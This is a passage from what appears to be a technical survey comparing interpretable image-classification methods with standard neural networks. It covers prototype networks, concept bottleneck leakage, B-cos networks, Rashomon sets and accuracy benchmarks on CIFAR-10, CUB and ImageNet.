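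Another drawback of the k-means centres is that they are averages, so there is no photograph to show the user. Replacing each centre with the nearest real image lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy from 95.59% to 94.04%. Using a vote among the nine nearest real images raised it to 95.34%.

The new part of the learning in IDEAL does differ from end-to-end training. A person can trace each prototype to its source, and engineers can add a class by adding prototypes without changing the existing ones. IDEAL's frozen features were also tested on five bird species, with coloured squares added to the training images of three of them. With a transformer, the frozen features gave better results than features fine-tuned on the marked images, which had come to depend on the squares. The advantage was much smaller with VGG-16 and ResNet-50.

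But the features still come from standard deep learning, and they determine what counts as near. IDEAL correctly identified one black-footed albatross because the nearest prototype, at a distance of 39.120, was of that species. The nearest sooty albatross was at 39.138, and even a groove-billed ani, a black bird with a heavy bill, was at 39.925. The pictures do not show what produced the deciding difference of 0.018. Angelov and colleagues accept that the similarity measure remains uninterpretable and treat this as a separate problem.

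*From Image Latent Space to Fuzzy Rules* (2026) applies rules to frozen features from a network for images of the digestive tract. It compares the rules only with other classifiers that use the same features, because a comparison with fully trained prototype networks could not separate the quality of the features from the effect of retraining them.

### Similar features in dissimilar pictures

"This looks like that" is a good explanation only if the network's measure of similarity matches what the user means by "looks like". Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) tested this in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, using three ProtoPNets trained on the bird photographs.

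In the first experiment, they chose a prototype of a bird's head that the network had sensibly matched to the head in a test image. They then altered small areas of the image so that the network would match the prototype somewhere else. No colour value changed by more than 8 on the scale from 0 to 255, which is too little for a person to see. In one example, the network matched the head prototype to the bird's stomach, with a higher similarity score than before. It still classified all the altered images correctly, so measuring its accuracy would not have revealed that the explanation had become absurd.

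An attacker has to design such changes, but the second experiment used a fault that could easily arise by accident. Hoffmann and colleagues heavily compressed the training images of 100 of the 200 species as JPEG files, a difference that might occur if the images came from different sources. Compressed test images of these species matched sensible prototypes. When the researchers used the uncompressed versions instead, the similarity scores dropped sharply and accuracy fell, though the images looked almost the same to people. The network had been using traces of compression as evidence, but its explanation did not reveal this because it showed only pictures of birds.

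The JPEG result is more serious for anyone who wants to find faults, because a stored patch shows the user what the network compared but not how the two patches were alike. A user would at least see Birchfield's white square in a prototype, but would not see compression. Hoffmann and colleagues found that training on altered images made the matches more robust but lowered accuracy. They call for caution but do not reject prototypes in general.

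A later fix tries to make the stored examples resemble the input. *Engram Memory Network* (Kim and Ha, 2026) requires the features retrieved from its stored examples to be good enough to redraw the image as well as classify it. Kim and Ha also score how closely each image resembles its prototypes. In one test, they train the system on broad categories and check whether the prototypes it selects belong to the same finer category as the image. Across five datasets, the system improved visual similarity by 17% over an earlier prototype transformer. They measured this similarity with other trained networks, so people might not agree with the scores. When Kim and Ha relaxed the constraints, accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose to 97.37%, but the explanations became somewhat worse.

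### Prototype networks in 2026

*ProtoQuant* (Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues, 2026) addresses another kind of instability, in which a small change to an irrelevant part of an image activates different prototypes. It freezes a trained classifier and learns a "codebook", a fixed list of typical patch features, without using class labels. It then learns a non-negative weight for how much each entry counts towards each class. On CUB-200-2011, ProtoQuant reached 82.5% with a ResNet-50, compared with 84.5% for the standard network. On a collection of flower photographs, it reached 95.4%, compared with 92.8% for the standard network.

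In the stability test, irrelevant changes lowered ProtoPNet's accuracy from 76.4% to 68.2%. ProtoQuant's accuracy fell only from 87.9% to 86.2% with a modern convolutional network, and from 85.2% to 84.9% with a transformer. Some of this stability may come from the newer networks ProtoQuant uses. The highlighted locations were less stable than the decisions. On a measure of how far they move, where lower is better, the transformer version scored 20.3, not much better than ProtoPNet's 24.0. Janusz and colleagues blame inaccurate methods of drawing the locations, which means that users cannot rely on the drawings.

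Prototype explanations can also be too long to read. In *SIDE*, Dubovik, Struski and colleagues (2025) examined an earlier system that attaches prototypes to frozen networks. For one ImageNet photograph, that system activated all 768 of its prototypes to some degree, and the top four accounted for 30% of the class score. Their method removes most of the links between prototypes and classes, then retrains the rest. It uses fewer than nine prototypes per ImageNet prediction on average, and they report higher accuracy than the earlier system achieved with the same transformer.

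In *DINO-QPM*, Zimmermann, Norrenbrock and Rosenhahn (2026) abandon prototypes because a network's measure of similarity may not match a person's judgement. They train a small network on top of frozen features from DINOv2, a large vision transformer trained without labels. An optimisation procedure then selects 50 of the resulting features and assigns exactly five to each species. A species' score is the sum of its five features, so the last layer for all 200 species can be written as a table with 1,000 ticks. This classifier was more accurate than an ordinary linear classifier on DINOv2's features.

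The short description makes it easy to see how the system distinguishes two species. Brewer's blackbird and the rusty blackbird share four of their five features. The shared features add the same amount to both scores, so the choice depends only on each bird's fifth feature. For Brewer's blackbird, that feature is strongest at the beak, which ornithologists also use to tell the two apart. The features have no names, however, so someone has to work out what each one detects from where it is active.

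*OPAL* (Carretero, Angulo and colleagues, 2026) returns to training everything at once. It gives each class its own few output channels and fixes the ideal output for that class in advance. With two classes and two channels each, the ideal outputs are (0.71, 0.71, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0.71, 0.71). At every position in the image, the network divides a total of one among the channels, and it then keeps each channel's highest share across all positions. If these are 0.9, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, the cosine similarity is 0.96 with the first class's ideal output and 0.19 with the second's, so the network predicts the first class.

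The user can see where in the image each channel was strongest. Carretero and colleagues report that OPAL was more accurate than the standard versions of the same networks, and they present its single training stage as an advantage over ProtoPNet. OPAL is a step back in the transparency of learning, because it returns to standard deep learning. Its "prototypes" are fixed directions in the output and do not correspond to stored photographs, so the user has no example to compare with that part of the image.

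### Passing the decision through named attributes

A concept bottleneck model explains its predictions with named attributes rather than example images. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues revived this older idea in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), after it had fallen out of favour when standard networks became more accurate. One network estimates attributes from the image, and a second model predicts the class from those attributes alone. For birds, the second model computes a single weighted sum of the attributes for each species.

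Suppose a photograph shows a northern cardinal, which is red with a crest and a black face, and the main alternative is a summer tanager, which is red without a crest. The estimates and weights might be as follows:

| Attribute | Estimate | Weight for cardinal | Weight for tanager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red body | 0.9 | 1 | 3 |
| Crest | 0.2 | 2 | −1 |
| Black face | 0.5 | 1 | −1 |

The cardinal scores 0.9 + 0.4 + 0.5 = 1.8 and the tanager scores 2.7 − 0.2 − 0.5 = 2.0, so the system wrongly chooses the tanager. A birdwatcher who sees the crest can change its value from 0.2 to 1. The cardinal's score becomes 3.4 and the tanager's 1.2, so the system chooses the cardinal. A standard network does not allow this correction because it has no unit that stands for "crest".

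Koh and colleagues trained the two parts in three ways. In independent training, the second model learns from the true attributes. In sequential training, it learns from the first network's estimates after that network is finished. In joint training, both parts learn together by reducing

class error + λ × attribute error

With λ = 0 this is standard deep learning, and with a very large λ it approaches sequential training. The results on CUB-200-2011, using 112 of its attributes, were:

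| Training | Species accuracy | Attribute accuracy | Species accuracy after a change of background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 76.0% | 96.6% | 51.8% |
| Sequential | 75.7% | 96.6% | 50.4% |
| Joint | 80.1% | 96.9% | 51.8% |
| Standard | 82.5% | 90.7% | 37.3% |

The standard network does not predict attributes, so Koh and colleagues estimated them afterwards from its features. For the last column, they pasted images of each species onto one kind of scenery during training and another during testing. The bottlenecks lost less accuracy because several species share each attribute, so the attribute appears against several backgrounds. They note that other attributes or other changes might not give the same benefit.

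The bottleneck lowered accuracy by 2 to 7 points on birds but did not lower it on a second task, grading arthritis in knee X-rays. The jointly trained model had a typical error of 0.418 on the 0-to-3 grading scale, compared with 0.441 for a standard network. A sequentially trained model matched the standard network with about a quarter of the data. The bottleneck may have done well on this task because radiologists define the grade using much the same attributes as the bottleneck uses.

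Correcting the predicted attributes also improved the results. When Koh and colleagues replaced just two of the ten X-ray attributes with their true values, the typical error fell from above 0.4 to about 0.3. On bird images, accuracy didn't improve much until they corrected several groups of attributes, such as all the wing colours. Independent training gained most, because its second model had learned from true attributes. The researchers took the corrections from the dataset's labels, so they measured the gains only for users who make no mistakes.

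This changes the objective in a way that prototypes do not. Each unit in one layer is assigned a specific task from the start, and engineers can check how well it performs that task. Below that layer is an ordinary Inception v3, trained by backpropagation, whose features are unnamed.

The bird labels also make the attributes less informative than they appear. Because the original annotations were noisy, Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the same attributes by majority vote. The network therefore has to predict the belly colour even when the photograph hides the belly, which it can do only by recognising the species from other evidence. In such cases, the system may in effect identify the species first and then fill in the attributes, although it is designed to work in the opposite order.

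### Hidden information in the attribute scores

Attribute estimates are usually fractions, which can carry more information than the name of the attribute. Suppose a network gives "red body" a value of 0.91 for cardinals and 0.97 for tanagers. A reader would take both values to mean "yes". But if the second model computes 100 × (value − 0.94), it gets −3 for the cardinal and 3 for the tanager, and can separate the species without using the crest or the face. Researchers call this leakage. The user sees a decision based on redness, but the network has used the value as a code for the species.

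*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) tested for leakage by shrinking the bottleneck to a single attribute. A model that uses only this attribute should do no better than one given its true value. The independent and sequential models did about as well as the model given the true value. The joint model did better, so its attribute score must have carried other information about the class, and the study concludes that "there is no concept bottleneck".

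Joint training encourages leakage because the class error passes back into the attribute network and reinforces any change that helps identify the class. Koh and colleagues had seen a sign of this on the X-rays. When they gave the attributes too little weight in joint training, correcting the attribute values made the predictions slightly worse, because the second model had learned to use something other than the attributes' stated meaning.

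The simplest remedy is to stop the class error from reaching the attribute network. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) recommends sequential training as a compromise. Independent training keeps the attributes closest to their human meaning, but its second model learns from true attributes and then has to use imperfect estimates. Sequential and independent training were both about 4 points less accurate than joint training at classifying birds. Some of joint training's advantage may therefore come from the leakage that makes its explanations unreliable.

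Another remedy, from Havasi and colleagues, turns each estimate into yes-or-no values. According to *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023), the system treats a score of 0.91 as a 91% chance of "yes", draws several random answers and averages the resulting predictions. The second model can then no longer magnify the difference between 0.91 and 0.97. If each prediction is a probability, that difference can change the average by at most 0.06 over many draws. This greatly reduces leakage through any one attribute, but 112 yes-or-no answers can still carry extra information in combination.

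### Attributes written by language models

Koh and colleagues needed people to label attributes for the training images, which is expensive. Newer versions, such as *Language in a Bottle* (2023), have a language model propose the attributes instead, and a network such as CLIP can then score how well each phrase fits an image. Engineers only have to train the final weights, and no unit learns from attribute labels, so these versions change the learning less than the original bottleneck did.

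Zimmermann and colleagues note that such methods still depend on text or additional trained networks, and that those using frozen features have struggled to reach competitive accuracy. They add that the text describes what is in the image but does not directly show where it is.

Leakage is harder to detect here because there are no attribute labels to check the scores against. A photograph of a cardinal whose crest is hidden may still match the phrase "a bird with a crest" because CLIP associates cardinals with crests.

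The number of phrases matters too. If each score is a weighted sum of the image's features, enough different phrases will preserve all the information in those features. Suppose an image has the features 0.3 and 0.5, and two phrases have the weights (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). The scores are 0.3 and 0.58, and anyone who knows the weights can calculate the original features from them. A linear classifier on these scores can do everything that a linear classifier on the features can, whatever the phrases mean. High accuracy with hundreds of phrases is therefore weak evidence that the system is using their meaning. Shorter lists would make better explanations but might lower accuracy.

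*Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification* (2026) describes a trend towards extending bottlenecks from image classifiers to language models and image generators. According to the paper, bottlenecks are more trustworthy than a model's written reasoning, because the model's final answer can draw on information that the written reasoning leaves out.

### Reducing the network to one weighted sum

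B-cos networks don't use stored examples or named attributes. Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022), in *B-cos Networks*, instead changed the weighted sum that every unit computes. An ordinary unit multiplies the length of its input x by the length of its weights w and by the cosine of the angle between them. A B-cos unit fixes the length of w at 1 and computes

‖x‖ × |cos|ᴮ × the sign of cos

With B = 1, the output is an ordinary weighted sum. For an input of length 1 whose cosine with the weights is 0.5, raising B to 2 lowers the output from 0.5 to 0.25. An input of the same length that points in the same direction as the weights still gives 1. The unit therefore responds strongly only to inputs that resemble its weights.

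The unit is also equivalent to a weighted sum whose weights shrink by an amount that depends on the input. In the example, halving each weight and taking an ordinary weighted sum gives the same 0.25. For a given image, each layer therefore acts as a table of weights, and multiplying the tables together gives one table for the whole network. A class's score is exactly the sum of the pixel values, each multiplied by its weight in this table.

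Böhle and colleagues point out that an ordinary ReLU network, like a B-cos network, reduces to a weighted sum for each image, but the ReLU network's weights usually look like noise. Training can make a B-cos network score the right class highly only by aligning its weights with patterns in the image, so the weights tend to resemble the object when displayed as a picture. The network also receives each colour value and its complement (r and 1 − r for red), so that black pixels can contribute to the sum.

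The follow-up, *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* (2023), adapted more modern networks. The table gives ImageNet top-1 accuracy from both studies:

| Network | B-cos | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121, 2022 study | 73.3% | 74.4% |
| ResNet-50, 90 passes through the data | 75.9% | 76.1% |
| ResNet-50, 600 passes | 79.5% | 80.9% |
| ResNet-152, 600 passes | 80.2% | 82.3% |
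| ConvNeXt-Tiny, 600 passes | 77.5% | 82.5% |

The loss in accuracy is small for older designs but reaches five points for ConvNeXt-Tiny. The follow-up attributes this partly to a training recipe that other engineers had tuned for the standard version. Training and running the 2022 networks also took up to 60% longer. A larger B makes the weights easier to read but lowers the network's accuracy, which fell on CIFAR-10 from 93.8% with B = 1.25 to 92.4% with B = 2.5.

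To test the explanations, the researchers joined nine photographs of different classes into a grid and measured the share of positive evidence for a class that fell on the correct photograph. For the ResNet-50 trained for 90 passes, the share was 90.2%. Integrated Gradients, one of the methods with mixed results in the sanity checks, scored 57.5% on the same network and 26.9% on the standard one. Spreading the evidence evenly would give 11%. The test used images that the networks had classified correctly and confidently, so it provides little evidence about explanations of mistakes.

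An exact sum can still leave out part of the reason for a decision, because the weights depend on the image. Suppose a unit with B = 2 has weights (1, 0) and receives the input (1, 1). The cosine and the output are both 0.71. The explanation attributes all of the output to the first number and leaves the second blank, because it contributes 0 × 1 = 0. But changing the second number to 0 aligns the input with the weights and raises the output to 1. The explanation divides up the score correctly but doesn't show that the second number lowered it. The transformer version has the same problem with attention, because the explanation treats the mixing proportions as fixed.

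B-cos networks still use standard deep learning, so they make decisions more transparent but not the learning process. Because the method needs only a different unit, other researchers have applied it widely, including to language and, in *B-cos GNNs* (2026), to graph neural networks.

The pictures also show where the evidence lies, but not which concept the network used. *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by inserting sparse autoencoders between B-cos layers. The rest of the network receives only the reconstructed activations, so reconstruction errors can lower accuracy, but the explanation still describes the network that made the prediction. Each class score is exactly the sum of its concepts' contributions, and each concept's activation is exactly the sum of contributions from the pixels. In one photograph of a school bus, a concept for the colour yellow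 contributed 4.3% of the "school bus" score. People still have to name each concept by looking at the images that activate it.

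## How the alternatives compare with standard networks in accuracy

Most of the systems described so far are less accurate than a comparable standard network, by a fraction of a percentage point to more than twenty points. Cynthia Rudin denies that a readable model has to be less accurate. She, Chen and colleagues wrote in *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) that there is "no scientific evidence" that readable models are less accurate in general, at least if the comparison covers the whole process of working with data.

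This claim rests partly on practical experience. INFORMS's *Amazing Things Come from Having Many Good Models* (2026), a report on Rudin's April keynote, describes an early project on New York's power grid. Engineers could not understand a black-box model's recommendations about which manholes to repair. With readable models, they could spot mistakes, and accuracy improved. The other basis for the claim is a mathematical argument about how many good models a dataset allows.

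### Many equally good models

The Rashomon set of a dataset contains every model that is about as accurate as the best one. Rudin argues that if this set is large, it probably includes a readable model.

Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, illustrate this with loan data from FICO, a credit-scoring company. The task is to use 23 facts about an applicant's credit history to predict whether they will default. Seven methods, including boosted trees and an eight-layer neural network, scored between 69.7% and 73.8%. The highest score came from a readable model that adds up a few small risk scores, and a decision tree with seven end points reached about 72%. The models used the data differently. When the researchers scrambled the figures for how much of their credit limit applicants were using, one model's error measure rose by 23%, but the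 readable model's did not change.

A large set of good models contains simple ones only if each complex model has a simple one close to it. We can picture all possible models as points on a map, with similar models near each other. If every point has a simple model within a mile, a region of good models with room for four separate one-mile-radius circles must contain at least four simple models, one in each circle. A region smaller than one circle may contain none.

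When outcomes are uncertain, more models are nearly as accurate as the best one. Suppose the best model can correctly predict whether a borrower will default only 73% of the time. In a test on 1,000 people, its score would typically vary by about 1.4 points from one sample to another, so the test could not reliably distinguish it from a simpler model that is one point less accurate. The score of a model with 99% accuracy would vary by only 0.3 points, so a one-point loss would be detectable. Developers also have to use simpler models on noisy data, because complex ones fit the noise. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) reports that on 19 datasets, restricting the choice to simpler decision trees or linear models increased the share of possible models that were nearly optimal.

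### From tables to pixels

In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) describes computer vision problems as not noisy, because a photograph that contains a chair always contains a chair, and accepts that very complex networks dominate the field. Rudin and colleagues (2024) add that the Rashomon set can be extremely small when a complicated function determines the labels exactly. MNIST's labels are not noisy either, but it is an exception because its classes are so far apart that almost any method does well.

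The condition about nearby simple models also looks doubtful for photographs. A single pixel means nothing on its own, unlike a fact such as the number of missed payments. A small decision tree can test only a few pixels, and moving a cat slightly to the left in the photograph can change the result of every test. Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, which Rudin co-wrote, concede that deep networks perform far better on images than traditional interpretable models.

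Rudin's claim about vision therefore concerns a different kind of model. In the 2023 Quanta Magazine interview *Cynthia Rudin Builds AI That Humans Can Understand*, she describes her group's vision systems as "high-complexity models", neural networks that have to reason by comparison with past cases. In their 2021 paper, Rudin and colleagues write that such networks lose no accuracy, citing ProtoPNet and concept bottlenecks among others. However, ProtoPNet made the newer networks less accurate, and concept bottlenecks lowered accuracy on birds but not on knee X-rays.

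Donnelly and colleagues were the first to approximate a Rashomon set for images. They could not compute the full set, so they kept the features and prototypes of a trained ProtoPNet fixed and varied only the final weights. This took less than 20 minutes for each of 18 combinations of network and dataset, and they could remove up to 100 random prototypes without lowering test accuracy. Many equally good last layers therefore exist for one set of features, but the experiment could not test whether equally good readable features exist.

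The original argument does apply to images when the outcome itself is uncertain. Nobody can tell for sure from a mammogram who will develop breast cancer years later. Rudin's team replaced opaque parts of a widely used model for this task with explicit comparisons between the left and right breast, and according to INFORMS the simpler model performed nearly as well. *TetrisCNN for interpretable detection of phases of matter* (2026) reports a similar result on noisy data from a quantum simulator, where a penalty on complexity removed the more complicated branches of a convolutional network with almost no change in accuracy. Accurate, readable models are thus more likely to be found for medical forecasts than for ImageNet.

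### Standard networks in 2026

Standard networks can now classify small photographs accurately with little computation. *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU* (Jordan, 2024) describes a convolutional network of about two million weights that reached 94% accuracy, the same as once reported for a person, after 3.29 seconds of training. A larger network reached 96% in 46 seconds. On MNIST, current methods reach about 99.87%, according to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026).

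*ViT-5* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) reports that, without outside data, a vision transformer with 22 million weights reached 82.2% accuracy on ImageNet-1k and one with 87 million reached 84.2%. A version with 305 million weights reached 86.0% on larger copies of the images. *Advancing Vision Transformer with Enhanced Spatial Priors* (2026) reports 86.6% at that image size.

Pretraining on outside data raises accuracy on the smaller datasets much further. *DINOv3* (2025) describes a transformer with seven billion weights, trained on unlabeled images. With a linear classifier trained on its frozen features, it scored 99.6% on CIFAR-10, 96.0% on CIFAR-100 and 92.4% on the CUB bird dataset.

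### The alternatives side by side

The last column of the table gives the standard network with the most similar data and training, not the best one available.

| Method | What is trained, and how | Outside pretraining | Test set | Accuracy | Nearest standard network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReduNet | weights calculated from 500 digits | none | MNIST | 89.8% | 93.2%, same design, all digits |
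| Language-model features, D-ID3 | written code and a random forest | the language model | MNIST | 96.9% | 98.7%, ResNet-50 |
| Convolutional Tsetlin machine | logical rules, by counters | none | MNIST | 99.3% | 99.6%, small ResNet |
| Green learning, E-PixelHop | filters from statistics, then boosted trees | none | CIFAR-10 | 76.2% | 89%, early convolutional network |
| Supervised Hebbian class network | all layers, by a local rule | none | CIFAR-10 | 80.7% | 82%, early convolutional network, no altered copies |
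| Composite of 22 Tsetlin machines | logical rules, by counters | none | CIFAR-10 | 82.8% | 82% to 89%, early convolutional networks |
| ASGE, VGG8 | layers by local goals, then a linear classifier | none | CIFAR-10 | 90.5% | 91.7%, same network |
| IDEAL | k-means prototypes on frozen features | very large image collection | CIFAR-10 | 95.6% | 98.5%, same transformer, fine-tuned |
| ProtoPNet, ResNet-34 | features and prototypes, by backpropagation | ImageNet | CUB, cropped | 79.2% | 82.3%, same network |
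| Concept bottleneck, joint | attributes and classes, by backpropagation | ImageNet | CUB | 80.1% | 82.5%, same network |
| ASGE, VGG8 | layers by local goals, then a linear classifier | none | ImageNet | 23.0% | 46.2%, same network |
| CRATE-Base | all layers, by backpropagation | none | ImageNet | 70.8% | 72.4%, ViT-Small |
| ToST-Small | all layers, by backpropagation | none | ImageNet | 77.9% | 80.5%, XCiT-Small |
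| B-cos ResNet-50 | all layers, by backpropagation | none | ImageNet | 79.5% | 80.9%, ResNet-50 |
| CRATE-α-Base | all layers, by backpropagation | ImageNet-21K | ImageNet | 81.2% | 84.0%, ViT-Base |

### Unfair comparisons

IDEAL's 95.6% on CIFAR-10 isn't directly comparable with green learning's 76.2%, because IDEAL starts from features that standard deep learning produced from a huge outside collection. A fair baseline for such a system is a linear classifier on the same frozen features. *Enhancing Interpretable Image Classification Through LLM Agents and Conditional Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) reports that its concept bottleneck scored 3.45% below this baseline. The paper also reports that a bottleneck with 512 random words as its "concepts" still classified well, so high accuracy on frozen features can be due to the features alone.

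Weak baselines also make the alternatives look more competitive than they are. The standard VGG8 in the ASGE study scored 46.2% on ImageNet, whereas *MAPS* (2026) lists 56.52% for AlexNet, a network from 2012. CRATE-Base is only 1.6 points behind the ViT-Small that CRATE's developers trained, but 11 points behind the network of the same size by Wang and colleagues. It also scores slightly below the 72.55% that *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training* (2026) reports for a ViT-Tiny, which has a quarter as many weights. The 11-point gap is unfair to CRATE, however, because a better training recipe would probably have improved its accuracy too.

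Training recipes matter most on small datasets, where standard networks benefit from training on altered copies of the images. Researchers who train their own method without such copies put it at a disadvantage in comparisons with published scores. In *Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol* (2026), a modern training protocol raised the accuracy of a vision transformer by 6.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 14.9 on CIFAR-100.

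How well a method compares can depend on which standard network it is compared with. The Tsetlin machine with Drop Clause scored 45.2% on CIFAR-100. *Exploring the Hierarchical Reasoning Model for Small Natural-Image Classification Without Augmentation* (2025) reports almost the same accuracy, 45.28%, for a small convolutional network trained without altered copies of the images. But *Can You Learn to See Without Images?* (2025) lists 68.52% for a vision transformer trained with a full set of modern training techniques, about 23 points above the Tsetlin machine.

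Small differences may also be due to chance. Jordan cites a typical standard deviation of 0.14 points between training runs on CIFAR-10. If other networks vary as much, a difference of less than about 0.4 points between single runs of two networks is weak evidence that one is more accurate.

Results on small images also create false confidence. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for ImageNet, contains 49 times as many numbers as a CIFAR photograph. Freiesleben and Zezulka distinguish between the claim that a model will do well on new images from the same source and the claim that it will do well on other image-classification problems, which needs further assumptions.

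### Harder images and larger models

Methods that replace backpropagation with local rules fall further behind it in accuracy as the datasets get harder. ASGE was 1.2 percentage points behind on CIFAR-10, 3.8 on CIFAR-100 and 23.1 on ImageNet. GCFF, the forward-forward method with separate groups of neurons, was 0.4 points behind on MNIST, 12.1 on CIFAR-10 and 16.0 on CIFAR-100. Gaps in points tend to grow partly because harder datasets leave more room for error, but ASGE's errors also grew relative to backpropagation's, from 14% more on CIFAR-10 to 43% more on ImageNet.

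Methods that keep backpropagation come much closer to the accuracy of standard networks. On ImageNet, B-cos ResNet-50, CRATE-Base, ToST-Small and CRATE-α-Base were between 1.4 and 2.8 points behind the networks in the table. But backpropagation may not be essential. The ASGE study cites 69.22% for a ResNet-18 whose layers get their targets from the layer above, about the same as the 69.78% that *MAPS* lists for GoogLeNet, an early standard network. This suggests that early layers need some information about what later layers require, which a strictly local rule does not provide.

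CRATE's accuracy gap with an ordinary transformer shrank from 4.8 points at about 6 million weights to 1.6 points at about 23 million. The gap between B-cos ResNet-50 and the standard network grew from 0.2 to 1.4 points when training lasted 600 passes through the training data instead of 90, because the standard network gained more from the extra training.

Tsetlin machines gain accuracy slowly as clauses are added. Using 32 times as many clauses raised the composite's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 79.5% to 82.8%, or about 0.66 points per doubling. If that rate continued, which is optimistic, the composite would need 17 more doublings to reach 94%, for a total of roughly 180 billion clauses. Jordan's networks cut their errors by a third, from 6% to 4%, with 20 times as much computation, while the 32-fold increase in clauses cut the Tsetlin composite's errors by only a sixth.

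### Where the alternatives match or win

The alternatives do best when there are few images or when experts define the outcome by a short list of signs. Examples are PixelHop on a few hundred clothing images, the concept bottleneck for knee X-rays, and green learning for outlining the heart. Rudin accepts black boxes for outlining, and in AIhub's *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity* (2026) gives organ contours as an example of output that a person can correct afterwards.

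When memory is limited, a local learning rule can be the better choice even if it is less accurate. On CIFAR-100, ASGE had to store less than a hundredth as much layer output during training as backpropagation did, which could make training possible on a small device. Saving energy is a weaker reason to use a local rule on small photographs. Jordan's 94%-accurate network trains in 3.29 seconds on one A100 chip, which draws at most about 400 watts, so training uses less than half a watt-hour. Energy savings matter more for large medical images, for devices without such a chip, and for systems that run constantly.

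### More computation or more engineering

In the 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton gave a general reason to expect standard networks to stay ahead. He argued that methods that build in human knowledge help at first, but general methods that can use more computation eventually overtake them. His examples include chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, where learned features replaced edge detectors and other hand-designed features.

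Sutton's argument is strongest against systems such as Bayesian program learning, whose designers specified what makes up a handwritten character, and Kartezio, which chooses from 42 ready-made operations. It is weaker against Tsetlin machines, green learning and local rules, which are also general methods. Under his argument, the winning method has to keep improving as computers get faster, but it doesn't have to be backpropagation.

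Defenders of readable methods can reply that far fewer people have worked on them. Engineering has greatly improved standard networks. The best CIFAR-10 result in 2011 was 80.5%, and Jordan calculates that it took 26 times as much computation as the 94% network, so the entire improvement came from better methods. Wang and colleagues raised a large vision transformer's accuracy on ImageNet from 84.85% to 86.00% just by choosing better versions of its components. Many readable methods are now about as accurate as standard networks were in 2011, and they have not had 15 years of such work from thousands of researchers.

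Some of that engineering supports the alternatives. Jordan's network takes its first-layer filters from a principal component analysis of small image patches instead of training them by backpropagation. Green learning does much the same, although Jordan also rescales the filters' outputs to equal variance. This layer more than doubled the speed of training. Filters with a clear statistical origin can therefore be as good as learned ones in the first layer, and green learning probably loses its accuracy in later layers.

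Engineers have often made readable methods more accurate by making them less readable. Green learning gained accuracy from thousands of boosted trees, Tsetlin machines from more than a million clauses, and CRATE-α from components that brought it closer to an ordinary transformer. *Deep Prototype Learning* notes that the prototype models that match black boxes need more complicated designs and training. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) argues that building an equally accurate interpretable model requires considerable specialist knowledge, so the trade-off may be between interpretability and effort rather than interpretability and accuracy.

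An experiment could distinguish between the two explanations. Researchers would train a readable method and a standard network on ImageNet-1k, with the same altered copies of the images and the same number of tuning runs. They would repeat the comparison at several amounts of computation, each ten times the last. They would also have to set a complexity limit beforehand, such as 20 features or rules per decision, so that the readable method could not gain accuracy by becoming unreadable.

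Suppose the standard network's error falls from 40% to 30% to 22.5% over three computing budgets, each ten times the last. If tuning brings the readable method's error to 60%, 45% and 34%, its error falls at the same rate, but it needs about 26 times as much computation to reach the same error. More engineering might close that gap. If no amount of tuning gets its error below 60%, 55% and 52%, the method itself is the limit, and faster computers would leave it further behind.

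## How much understanding the alternatives give

A readable method may justify losing a few points of accuracy if people understand it better than a standard network. Most of the alternatives make only one part of the system clearer, so whether people understand them better depends on which part they want to understand.

### Lipton's terms and a formal definition

Lipton's algorithmic transparency is closest to transparency of learning, but it requires less. A proof that training always reaches the same solution is enough, even if nobody can explain why a particular weight came out as 0.3. Decomposability, an intuitive explanation for every part, is the core of transparency of the model. Simulatability concerns both the model and its decisions, since it could refer, as Lipton notes, to the size of the whole model or to the work needed for one prediction. A decision tree with ten levels can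 contain 1,023 tests, but each image passes through only ten, so a person could follow any decision on paper without understanding the whole tree.

The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) treats the three terms as levels, so that a simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. Vision systems don't fit this order. Kartezio's five-step program for outlining tumours is short enough to simulate, but a random search produced it. Anyone can add up the five features that DINO-QPM uses for each bird species, but those features have no names.

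Lipton also described a trade-off between training that is easy to analyse and inputs that are easy to interpret. A linear model's training is easy to analyse, but the model often needs heavily engineered inputs to match a deep network, which can work on raw inputs with an obvious meaning. Green learning has a similar trade-off, because the origin of its filters is known but the later ones measure nothing that a person would recognise.

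Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, propose a formal definition. They define interpretability for a particular user, who has a vocabulary of concepts and limited time, and set three conditions:

1. The model and the user must mean the same thing by each concept. If enlarging an apple raises the user's score for "size", it must also raise the model's.
2. The concepts must determine the output. If a model identifies an apple because it is small and round, changing the background must not change the answer.
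3. The model may combine concepts only in ways that the user can work through. A rule with a thousand conditions fails, however clear each condition is.

The definition helps sort known faults by the condition they break. Prototype networks break the first condition when their measure of similarity differs from a person's. Leakage breaks the second, because a concept bottleneck's output can change while every attribute, read as a plain yes or no, stays the same. A Tsetlin machine with a million clauses breaks the third. But none of the conditions concerns training, so a model could meet all three without anyone knowing why its weights have their values. Barbiero and colleagues also conclude that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is an artefact of how people design models. Their main demonstration uses language models, so it remains unclear whether this conclusion holds for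 photographs.

### Measuring faithfulness

Researchers can test an explanation against the model without involving users. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, compare three measures. In each, s is the model's score for the class it predicted:

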